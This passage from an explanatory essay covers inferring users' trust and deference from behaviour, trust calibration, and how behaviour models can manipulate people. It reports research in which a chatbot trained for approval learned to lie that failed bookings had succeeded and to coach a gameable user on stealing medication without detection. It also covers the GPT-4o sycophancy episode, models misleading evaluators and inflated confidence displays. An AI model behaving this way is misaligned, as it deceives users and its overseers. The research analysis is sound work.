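Even if the model predicts well and most of its flags hold up, there are two possible explanations. The model may have detected a real condition that helps cause the person's behaviour, or its score may only summarise that behaviour. In the second case, calling Hana deferential means that she has pasted answers quickly and will probably do it again.

Accurate predictions of the behaviour fit both readings, as with the model of code acceptance that relied heavily on the editor's version. To support the first reading, the score has to predict things that a summary of past behaviour wouldn't. If Hana is deferring, she should miss a planted error in a different kind of task, struggle to explain the answer, and do better when someone makes her check it. If the score predicts only more fast pasting, it is better described as a measure of fast pasting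 than of deference.

Some quantities, such as a person's reliance rate, only summarise behaviour, so there is no hidden state to check. The rate does not by itself prove that the person trusts the system or has stopped thinking.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan show how the difference can matter with an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to buy only small bags. The pantry orders larger and larger bags, and the owner eats them all, so its predictions are excellent. That would be a success if the aim were to sell snacks, but the owner bought the pantry to stock what they want to have in the house, and eating a bag of Doritos is poor evidence of that.

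Many uses don't require any claim about the mind. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. A forecast is enough to decide about the umbrella, but the policymaker also needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Hiding an unwanted code suggestion is like taking the umbrella, and sending a reminder is like paying for the dance. Other uses depend on the person really being in the state:

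| Use | What has to be true | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a code suggestion | The programmer would probably reject it | Accuracy on later suggestions, including some shown at random |
| Choosing who gets a reminder | The reminder changes what these people do | A randomised trial |
| Telling users that they have stopped checking | They have stopped checking | Planted errors and records of what they opened |
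| Restricting an account because its owner is vulnerable | The owner is at higher risk of harm | Several independent measures, a low rate of false alarms and a chance for the owner to reply |
| Overruling a person's denial | The person is in the state and is wrong about it | All of the above, plus evidence of how often such denials are wrong |

The last three uses need the first reading, though it doesn't have to be certain in every case. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that even a partial inference can be useful. A pantry that merely treated eating Doritos as weak evidence of what its owner wants would already be an improvement. But a company shouldn't tell people what is going on in their minds if it only has evidence that its model predicts behaviour.

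### When people recognise themselves

If a company shows people the evidence for an inferred state, their agreement supports the inference but doesn't confirm it. Suppose Hana sees a chart of her last 50 pastes, 41 of them within five seconds, and says, "You're right, I've stopped reading these." She may now remember occasions that she hadn't connected before, but people also recognise themselves in information that has nothing to do with them.

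In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), people wrote while an "E-meter" appeared to rate the mood of their text. The ratings were random, but the median user rated the meter's accuracy 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 ("slightly accurate"). Many had deliberately tested it, and many made excuses for it when it didn't match their mood. At least one seemed to think it had detected what they really felt rather than what they wrote.

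*The nature of alpha modulation through neurofeedback* (2025) found something similar with brain signals. Some participants received genuine feedback on their brain activity and others a sham version. Afterwards, the two groups felt about equally in control of the feedback and were about equally inclined to believe it was random. The evidence that the groups didn't differ was only moderate, with Bayes factors of about 3.8. A sham brain signal is also harder to spot than a false description of one's own working day.

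Testing whether users recognise themselves therefore requires a control group. The company could show half the users their own chart and the other half somebody else's, without telling them which they got. If 70% recognised themselves in the real chart and 60% in the false one, a user who reported recognition would have only a 54% chance of having seen their own chart (70 ÷ 130), barely above the 50% they started with. If only 10% recognised themselves in the false chart, the chance would be 88%. Even then, users would have confirmed only the pattern of pasting, not that they were deferring, and the chart might have suggested that explanation to them.

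Seeing the result can also change how people feel. In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatch users, people who were certain of their feelings trusted themselves over the watch, but data suggesting they were in a worse state sometimes made them worry. If someone feels anxious after reading that they are anxious, their agreement doesn't show that the watch was right beforehand.

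The most useful responses give the company new information that it can check. If Hana says she stopped reading the answers in March, when her team lost two people, the company can see whether her pasting changed that month. If she says she had the contract open on paper, a colleague may have seen it on her desk. The flag would then be wrong even though the record of the five-second paste is accurate.

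## Using predictions to calibrate trust

If the company's detector passes those tests, the company can use it to help Hana rely on the chatbot when it is probably right and check it when it isn't. *Trust calibration* means bringing a person's trust and reliance into line with how reliable a system is. An adaptive assistant attempts this one answer at a time:

1. Estimate how much the user trusts the AI, or how likely they are to accept its answer.
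2. Estimate how likely the answer is to be right.
3. Compare the two.
4. Intervene only if they don't match.

For the chatbot's claim that a contract has a 60-day notice period, there are four possibilities:

| | The answer is probably right | The answer is probably wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hana's trust is high | Do nothing | Make her pause, or give her a reason to doubt the answer |
| Hana's trust is low | Show her support for the answer, such as the clause in the contract | Do nothing, since she will probably check |

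The second step can only produce a probability, because an assistant that knew its answer was wrong could simply correct it.

### Explanations that depend on trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea on laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In most of the experiments the researchers simulated the AI. The version with accurate confidence was right 71% of the time, and the overconfident version 64%. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

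Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust correlated with the switch rate at 0.80 to 0.95, whereas Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25. Much of the gap is probably due to the method of calculation, because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions and correlated each trust rating with the average switch rate at that rating, which removes most of the noise in individual decisions. They also asked about trust just before each new problem instead of once at the end.

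They then added explanations written by GPT-4o. When a participant's trust was below 5, the AI gave three or four sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave a *counter-explanation* giving one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. The table compares these moments with similar moments in a group that got no explanations. It covers only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

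| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance (rejecting right answers) fell by 13% to 31% | Over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Fell by 9% to 38% | Fell by 19% to 36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10% to 19% | Rose by 8% to 20% |

The second row is the most informative. Total inappropriate reliance is the share of the AI's right answers that people reject plus the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100%, and so does someone who never follows it. The total falls only if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

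Explanations worked less well when the AI gave them every time. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate, and constant counter-explanations made laypeople with high trust do worse when the AI was overconfident. Results were best when the AI used both kinds in one session, each at a different level of user trust.

The approach also worked with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions:

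| | No intervention | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The improvement in accuracy is smaller when averaged over all questions. Suppose people disagree with the AI on 40 of 100 questions and have very low or high trust on 20 of those 40. Raising accuracy on those 20 from 58.4% to 67.8% gives about two more right answers per 100 questions.

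The experiments also skipped the second step of the loop. The AI gave a counter-explanation whenever trust was high, even if its answer was right. Laypeople working alone were right 67% of the time, and the AI was right 71% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the AI was right in about 55% of their disagreements, so it must have given many counter-explanations against correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare trust with the AI's reliability instead of using trust alone.

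The comparison between groups is also weakened because an explanation can change how much someone trusts the AI later, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may come from different kinds of people. Comparing all disagreements largely avoids this problem. The adaptive groups still did better in almost every case, but by a smaller margin, and the researchers did not test those differences for significance. Participants who got a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and no group had the same wait without the explanation.

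### Estimating trust without asking

These interventions depended on participants rating their trust after every problem, which few people would do at work. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from the interaction history. Their five methods included the AI's accuracy on its last five answers, the difference between its accuracy and the user's, and a running score:

new score = r × (1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − r) × old score

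If, for illustration, r is 0.3 and the score starts at 0, one right answer raises the score to 0.3, and a wrong answer then lowers it to −0.09.

The estimates correlated with reported trust at 0.25 to 0.51 on 900 interactions from 30 new participants. No method detected either high or low trust with an F1 above 0.5. A detector with an F1 of 0.5 might miss half of the moments it should find and be wrong about half of those it flags. An assistant using such a detector would sometimes give supporting explanations to people who already trusted the assistant too much.

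Software might still be able to infer trust. The running score starts every user at the same level, although people arrive with different attitudes, and it ignores pauses and wording. But it also uses whether each answer was correct, information that an assistant in ordinary use rarely has.

One alternative is to predict reliance directly, as the hidden Markov model did with more success. Another is to ask users something they can report more easily, such as how confident they are in their own answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants, who had rated that confidence from 1 to 5. Each extra point multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58, so someone with a 50% chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. The sample is small.

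### Pauses and other friction

*Friction* means deliberately slowing users down. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives examples such as an extra click or a disclaimer at a critical point in a decision. Adaptive friction slows users down only when they seem likely to need it.

Srinivasan and Thomason made laypeople wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer whenever their trust was above 8. Over-reliance fell and accuracy rose. When trust was below 5, the AI instead displayed a message for ten seconds saying that it was thinking, but it did no extra reasoning and the message did not help.

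A pause has practical advantages over a counter-explanation. It can't contain a false argument, and if the AI was right, the user loses only ten seconds. Pausing on 20 of 100 answers would take just over three minutes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites initial evidence that users may prefer systems that don't reduce their over-reliance, so a company that optimises for satisfaction has a reason to remove friction meant to reduce it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that some interventions also backfire or turn over-reliance into under-reliance.

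It is also unclear how far results from single questions apply to AI agents, which work in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that following a plan while an agent carries it out is much more demanding than evaluating a search result. Ten seconds may be enough to reconsider a science question, but not to work out what an agent changed in the last 40 files.

### Comparing the person with the AI

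High trust in an unreliable AI is sometimes justified. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right, Hana should follow it when her own chance is 50%, but not when it is 75%.

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate both the participant's and the AI's chances of being right. Participants first judged alone whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Software turned their answers into a set of decision rules, which they could edit. For each new case, the software applied the rules to similar people whose incomes were known. The participant's estimated chance of being right was the share of these people the rules judged correctly, with closer matches counting for more. The AI's estimated chance was its own confidence.

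In a test with 30 people, the estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with participants' actual accuracy. The main experiment, with 293 people, compared three ways of using them:

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates beside the AI's answer | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer at once if the AI seemed likelier to be right, otherwise only after answering alone | 76.7% |
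| The AI's answer only if it seemed likelier to be right, with an explanation in every case | 75.4% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time, so all three methods did better than either the person or the AI alone. Only the fourth row was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027, compared with 0.078 for the other two). Among participants who saw both estimates, 23% doubted that software could judge their ability. When the AI sometimes hid its answer, participants seemed to become sceptical even of its good advice. Ma and colleagues also warn that if the software underestimates someone, it may lead them to accept wrong advice when they would have been right alone.

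Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct people's confidence in themselves instead. In a test without AI, people's confidence matched their accuracy better when they considered why the opposite answer might be right, or got feedback on how well the two had matched so far. The first method was more tiring and less popular. When people later worked with an AI, calibrating their confidence reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy but did not reduce over-reliance.

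### Changing the displayed confidence

A behaviour model can also be used to choose what number to show. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this before chatbots were in wide use. They trained one model to predict whether people would change their answer after advice, with an AUC above 0.81, and another to predict by how much. They used these models to find the distortion of the displayed confidence that should lead to the best final answers:

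displayed confidence = logistic(α × a + β), where a = ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the real confidence. If α and β are both 1 (invented values), a real confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and 90% appears as 96%. The distortion never changes the recommended answer. The researchers applied it to everyone in the same way, so this method doesn't require estimating an individual user's state.

The study compared real and inflated confidence on four tasks with 50 people each in the United States, then repeated two of the tasks in Britain. In the British groups, inflating confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for identifying the period of a painting and by 1.7 points for recognising a city. The gain in accuracy was significant in the two countries combined.

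The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right 90% of the time about paintings and 87% about cities, while people in the earlier data got 64% and 71% right before seeing any advice. Inflated confidence therefore helped by pushing people towards advice that was more accurate than their own answers, but it would do harm if the advice were less accurate.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, argue that such distortion is risky. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when confidence was high for right answers and low for wrong ones, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. This is good evidence that people act on displayed confidence. It doesn't contradict the results of Vodrahalli and colleagues,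 because they raised all the confidence values without reversing their order.

Distorting an AI's stated confidence may also stop working as users gain experience with it. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people who use an AI repeatedly learn to correct for biases in its stated confidence. Users who find that an AI is right only 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence may start to discount its reports, and may then rely too little on another system whose reported 80% is accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how people adapt over time.

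Honestly showing users how reliable the AI is can also help, but not always. In *Who Should I Trust*, showing the AI's confidence did not improve accuracy. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing its confidence made people rely on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. However, showing its past performance probably led people to rely on it more even when it was wrong.

### Misleading people for their own good

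Showing someone a false number to improve their decision is manipulation, even if it works. Suppose a doctor will start a risky treatment only if a diagnosis is at least 75% likely. The real figure is 60%, but the screen displays 80%, so the doctor starts a treatment they would otherwise have withheld. Showing false numbers may improve accuracy on average, but it deprives people of information they need to weigh the risks themselves.

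Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users and say that the method isn't suitable for practical use. They also suggest that inflating the displayed confidence could act as a nudge, because people don't fully absorb what a figure like 70% means. They have a point, since someone who treats a displayed 80% as a 60% chance ends up with an accurate belief if the actual chance is 60%. But the same display deceives anyone who reads it literally, and the software doesn't identify which users do.

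One reply is to tell users about the intervention. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend disclosing that the assistant is modelling their trust. Disclosure also shows which methods depend on deception. A forced pause still makes people wait after they learn why it is there, but an inflated confidence score may lose its effect once people know to discount it. The false message about thinking, which didn't work anyway, also depends on deception.

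Another reply is that users can consent to being misled. People set their clocks five minutes fast to avoid being late, and a doctor who knows they ignore the AI too often might similarly ask for software that exaggerates its confidence. That seems acceptable if the doctor can turn it off and see the real figure. Consent is weaker when an employer requires the software, and the doctor can't consent on behalf of the patient. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) proposes influencing users' confidence in themselves to improve joint performance. This also requires users' consent if it leaves them with a false view of their own ability.

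The third reply is to add only true information. This rules out inflated confidence, but a selection of true statements can still mislead. If an assistant gives doubters only supporting reasons and believers only objections, each group sees half of the case. A button that reveals the other half would largely solve this. Changing the order of information can also be a problem. Ma and colleagues' 2023 interface showed the AI's answer first partly because people tend to stick to what they see first, and in their 2024 paper they say that such nudging may compromise users' autonomy.

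Explanations also have to be true. In the main experiments of *Adjust for Trust*, GPT-4o wrote supporting explanations for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, so a doctor with low trust could get a plausible argument for a false diagnosis. The version with Llama was better in this respect because its counter-explanations reflected real disagreement in the model's output. It solved each problem ten times, gave the majority answer, and took its counter-explanation from an attempt that had reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed, it gave no counter-explanation.

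Of these methods, a disclosed pause and an argument that reflects the model's real uncertainty are much easier to defend than a false number. They also improved decisions, so anyone defending a false number would need evidence that it works better. Honest methods still need limits, because a company can also optimise explanations to push people towards whatever it wants.

### Showing users the estimate

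People can object to an inference more easily if they can see it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a display beside a chatbot that showed the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. These are stable characteristics, but the same design could display an estimate of a passing state, such as "probably deferring".

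The estimates came from activations inside the chatbot, Llama 2 13B. Activations are the thousands of numbers the model uses to represent each piece of text in a conversation. The researchers trained *linear probes*, which are logistic classifiers that take activations as inputs, on 13,900 conversations in which language models played users with known characteristics.

The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on synthetic conversations they had not been trained on. With 19 real participants, accuracy for age, gender and education averaged 78% after six turns. Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The language models may have played men more realistically than women, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

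Users could also change an estimate. The software then shifted the activations in the direction associated with the new value, and the chatbot answered again. The chatbot had suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were none. When one participant did the same, a ten-day trip to the Maldives was shortened to eight days. A woman got better answers when she set her gender to male.

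An estimate could therefore be wrong about the user but still accurately show how the chatbot had classified them. One man saw that the chatbot had classified him as female, which explained why it kept suggesting dresses. Users could correct such mistakes with the dashboard's controls.

Some participants trusted the chatbot less after discovering stereotypes through the dashboard, which seems justified. Ten linked their trust to how accurately the chatbot had guessed who they were, but a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly may still give them the wrong ticket price for a museum. Five participants found the inferences uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, participants strongly wanted to see the inferences, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7.

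A man who changes "female" to "male" is correcting a fact he knows, but users can't confirm whether they are deferring. If Hana changes "probably deferring" to "not deferring", she may be wrong, though she has also made it clear that she doesn't want the pauses. The assistant can stop them without recording her edit as proof that the estimate was false.

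## Using predictions to steer and exploit people

An assistant that predicts Hana will accept a wrong answer can warn her. Someone who wants her to accept it can use the same prediction to choose the presentation she is most likely to accept. This needs no new model, because a behaviour model contains no goal. Whoever runs it picks the decision they want and searches for the input that makes that decision most likely.

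### One model, opposite targets

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tried both uses with the same behaviour models. Participants judged cases with an AI that gave a recommendation and an explanation. The explanation was a list of scores for how much each feature had supposedly counted for or against the recommendation. In a task about income, a high score for "education" would mean that the person's education had pushed the AI towards predicting a high income.

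The researchers first collected decisions from people who saw either explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, or randomly altered versions of those explanations. For each of four tasks, they then trained a small neural network to predict a participant's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation.

| Task | Accuracy of the AI | People in the training data | Accuracy of the behaviour model |
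|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? | 76% | 78 | 0.74 |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | 80 | 0.79 |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 72 | 0.65 |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 42 | 0.76 |

Each person made 15 decisions for $1.20 and a possible $1 bonus, so participant payments for one model's data came to between about $50 and $180. The accuracy figures are hard to judge without a baseline, since always predicting that people would agree with the AI would have scored about 73% in the study by Spillner and colleagues. The models' accuracy matters less than whether explanations designed with them changed what people did.

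To design an explanation, the researchers chose the decision they wanted and solved this problem:

e′ = the e that maximises P(person decides ŷ | x, m, e), subject to sign(Σ eᵢ) = m

Here x is the case, m is the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1), ŷ is the target decision and e is the list of scores. The software looks for the explanation that the behaviour model predicts is most likely to produce the target decision. The final condition requires the sum of the scores to have the same sign as the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation doesn't openly contradict it.

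The search started from random scores rather than a genuine explanation, and it didn't need access to the AI. Only the condition on the total tied the finished explanation to how the AI had reached its answer.

In the adversarial arm, the target decision depended only on the case's group. New participants then saw either the adversarial explanations or genuine ones from LIME or SHAP, alongside the same AI predictions. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between the two groups in false positives (wrongly answering yes) and in false negatives (wrongly answering no).

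| Task | Target "yes" | Target "no" | Gap that grew significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men | Women | False positives |
| Reoffending | Black defendants | White defendants | False positives |
| Biased text | Text leaning Democratic | Text leaning Republican | False negatives |
| Toxic text | Text about White victims | Text about Black victims | None at the 5% level, though false positives came close |

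Three of the eight comparisons (two kinds of error in each of four tasks) were significant at the 5% level. If the explanations had no effect, we would expect less than one on average, so the effect is probably real. But it is less consistent than Li and Yin suggest when they describe people as "easily influenced".

In the benign arm, the explanations were designed to steer participants towards the answer most likely to be correct. The researchers estimated that answer by combining people's independent judgements with the AI's, which was generally more accurate than using either alone. These explanations made participants significantly more accurate than LIME or SHAP did on the income, reoffending and biased-text tasks. They made no difference on the toxic-text task, where participants were already right more than 80% of the time.

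Participants also rated how transparent, useful, comprehensible and satisfying the explanations were, how well the explanations matched their own reasoning, and how much they trusted the AI. Neither arm's ratings differed significantly from those of genuine explanations. This doesn't show that people can't detect manipulation, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. A study with about 80 people in each group would also miss a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. Still, the result means a company could not count on a satisfaction survey to reveal that somebody had tampered with its explanations.

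The behaviour models included no information about the individual participant. Everyone in a group saw the same explanation for the same case, so the manipulation exploited tendencies that people share and didn't require detecting who was deferring at that moment. Li and Yin conclude that companies should secure their records of how people respond to AI, since anyone who obtains them can train a behaviour model.

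### An adversary that learns from simulated people

Influence often builds up over many decisions, whereas an explanation affects one. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network on records of people playing simple games until it could predict a player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first by trial and error, because real people would have been far too slow for this stage. They then tested the adversary on people recruited online.

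In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face when their choice earned a reward. The adversary had to allot exactly 25 rewards to each square while trying to make players prefer one of them, the target. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice. If a player tended to return to the target after trying the other square without reward, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after the player left it.

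An adversary trained on human choices got simulated people to choose the target 76% of the time, compared with 58% for an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm and tested on the same simulated people.

In a second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how a particular player was doing. Players made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials when the adversary chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary increased errors partly by placing more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

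The third game most resembles a confidence trick. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much as they like. For example, if the investor sends 10, the trustee receives 30. If the trustee then returns 10, both finish the round with 20. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee.

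Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries against the same model of human investors. The first was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously early on, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The second was trained to make its total earnings equal to the investor's. It also built trust early, but later repaid in proportion to what the investor had sent. Both did better at their own goal than a trustee who repaid random amounts.

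The selfish adversary beat a random trustee, which is weak evidence that it had learnt something about people, since a trustee who simply kept more of the money might have done the same. Its early generosity is better evidence, because it gave up money to attract larger investments. But these are short games with artificial rewards, and real targets can walk away or ask a friend.

### Exploitation that nobody designed

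Li and Yin, and Dezfouli and colleagues, deliberately gave their software a harmful target. A company can give its software a similar target without meaning to, by training a chatbot to win users' approval or a coding assistant on accepted suggestions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training for approval on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training.

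The training loop has four steps:

1. The chatbot answers thousands of simulated users.
2. Another language model plays each user and rates the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated conversations become examples to imitate, and the worst-rated become examples to avoid.
4. The chatbot trains on these, and the loop starts again.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learnt it within a few rounds. In a booking task, where users disliked hearing about errors, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In a therapy task, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about taking medication from work to sell for gambling money. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

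The researchers accept that most people would not reward such advice from a therapist. They therefore repeated the therapy task but made only a few of the users "gameable", meaning that they could be influenced by harmful means to give positive feedback. The rest rated good advice highly. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learnt to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

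A chatbot earns the most approval by encouraging bad habits in the 2% of users who approve of that and discouraging them in the 98% who don't. Training reinforces any distinction that raises the ratings, so no developer has to write a rule for finding gullible people.

It is also hard to notice from outside. On standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. Someone who inspected 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user (0.98^50).

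#### Simulated users and planted cues

One objection is that no real person gave any of this feedback, so the results might only show how one language model can get positive feedback from another. Another is that the chatbot didn't have to work out which users were gameable, because their profiles made it almost explicit. The researchers had asked for profiles implying that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

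Williams and colleagues reply to the first point that their argument requires only a small minority of users who sometimes reward harmful answers, not that typical users behave like the simulated ones. Those few might like to be agreed with, be unable to see what the chatbot did, or not feel the harm until later. Williams and colleagues did not test real users because repeatedly releasing and retraining such a chatbot would be expensive and possibly unethical. This is a reasonable defence of the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism operates outside a simulation.

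They tested the second objection by changing the cues. For these follow-ups, half of the users were gameable:

| What distinguished gameable users | What the chatbot learnt |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear hints in the user's message, with no profile | To target them, faster than with the original profiles |
| Hints that were hard to spot | It struggled with one exchange, but had no trouble with two |
| Nothing in the opening message, only later replies | Harmful answers in 75% of gameable users' conversations and 20% of the others' |
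| A liking for red instead of blue | To target them, faster than with the original profiles |

The favourite-colour test is the best answer to the objection. Liking red doesn't suggest gullibility, so the chatbot must have learnt the connection from the ratings. The original profiles may have slowed its learning, since a safety-trained model might be more careful with someone described as gullible. But learning that a preference for red predicts approval isn't the same as recognising a vulnerable state of mind.

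The follow-ups also don't show that a chatbot could find a 2% minority from faint cues. Suppose the third row's rates of 75% and 20% still applied when only 20 of 1,000 users were gameable. The chatbot would give harmful answers to 15 of those 20 and to 196 of the other 980, so most of the people it harmed would rate it badly. Training would then probably discourage the behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on how common gameable users are.

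Two remedies worked less well than the researchers had hoped. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the chatbot replaced lies about bookings with subtler attempts to talk the user out of booking, such as asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

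#### The GPT-4o update

A few months after that paper appeared, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it too eager to please. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

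The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's early account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also cites too much focus on short-term feedback as a cause.

OpenAI had some warning. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a randomised test seemed to like it, and the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. Its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. When a model is worse because it seeks approval, a test that measures approval will tend to make it look better.

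This episode partly supports the simulations by showing that real ratings can favour agreeable answers and that a company can miss the problem when it looks at averages. OpenAI describes a general change in the model's behaviour and doesn't report that it singled anyone out, so this is not a case of targeting. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the shift came from the ratings.

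Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues have since tested whether real users reward flattery. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

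Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, a study of 3,285 people that covered political topics. Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and thought they were unbiased, even though these chatbots made their views more extreme.

These studies show that people do approve of answers that may be bad for them, which the simulations did not show. The researchers set the chatbots' behaviour in advance, so the studies can't show that training on such approval would teach a chatbot to find the most responsive users. The closest study of training with human judges is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2024). After training to earn approval, a model got better at convincing time-pressed evaluators that its wrong answers were right, without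 getting better at the tasks. It had no information about individual evaluators, so it could only learn tricks that worked on most of them.

### Selling to a mood or a personality

Advertisers were interested in people's states long before chatbots. In May 2017, Darren Davidson reported in *The Australian* on a leaked document from Facebook's Australian office. The document said the company could work out from posts and photos when young people, some only 14, felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and when they needed a confidence boost. The story spread as proof that Facebook let advertisers target insecure teenagers.

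Facebook called the report misleading. It said it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. It also said the research had not gone through the company's usual review.

The document is evidence that employees thought such an ability would impress advertisers. Teenagers were exploited only if Facebook's software identified their moods correctly, advertisers used the results, and teenagers were easier to sell to when they felt insecure. The published reports don't establish any of these. The last is the least obvious, since a miserable teenager might buy more make-up or might not feel like shopping.

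#### Persuasion profiles

Maurits Kaptein and colleagues took a more direct approach and recorded which kind of appeal works on each person. Some people respond to an expert's recommendation, others to hearing what most people do, and others to hearing that an offer ends tonight. A *persuasion profile* estimates how strongly one person responds to each kind of appeal.

In *Adaptive Persuasive Systems* (2012), Kaptein, Boris de Ruyter and colleagues measured these tendencies with a questionnaire and then sent 73 people text messages for two weeks to discourage snacking. Participants cut down more when the messages used the kind of appeal they had scored as most susceptible to than when the appeal was chosen at random or deliberately mismatched. The sample is small, but the comparison with mismatched messages is a good one because all the messages had the same aim.

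Software can also learn a persuasion profile from behaviour by trying different appeals and recording how the person responds. In *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*, Kaptein and Dean Eckles (2010) warned that a company can learn such a profile in one setting and apply it in another, because it describes which means of persuasion work on a person. For example, a profile that helped someone eat fewer biscuits could later be used to advertise biscuits to them. A music recommender's record of someone's taste, by contrast, is of limited use for selling them insurance. Kaptein and Eckles add that persuasion profiling generally works worse when people know about it, which gives companies a reason not to disclose it.

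#### Advertisements matched to personality

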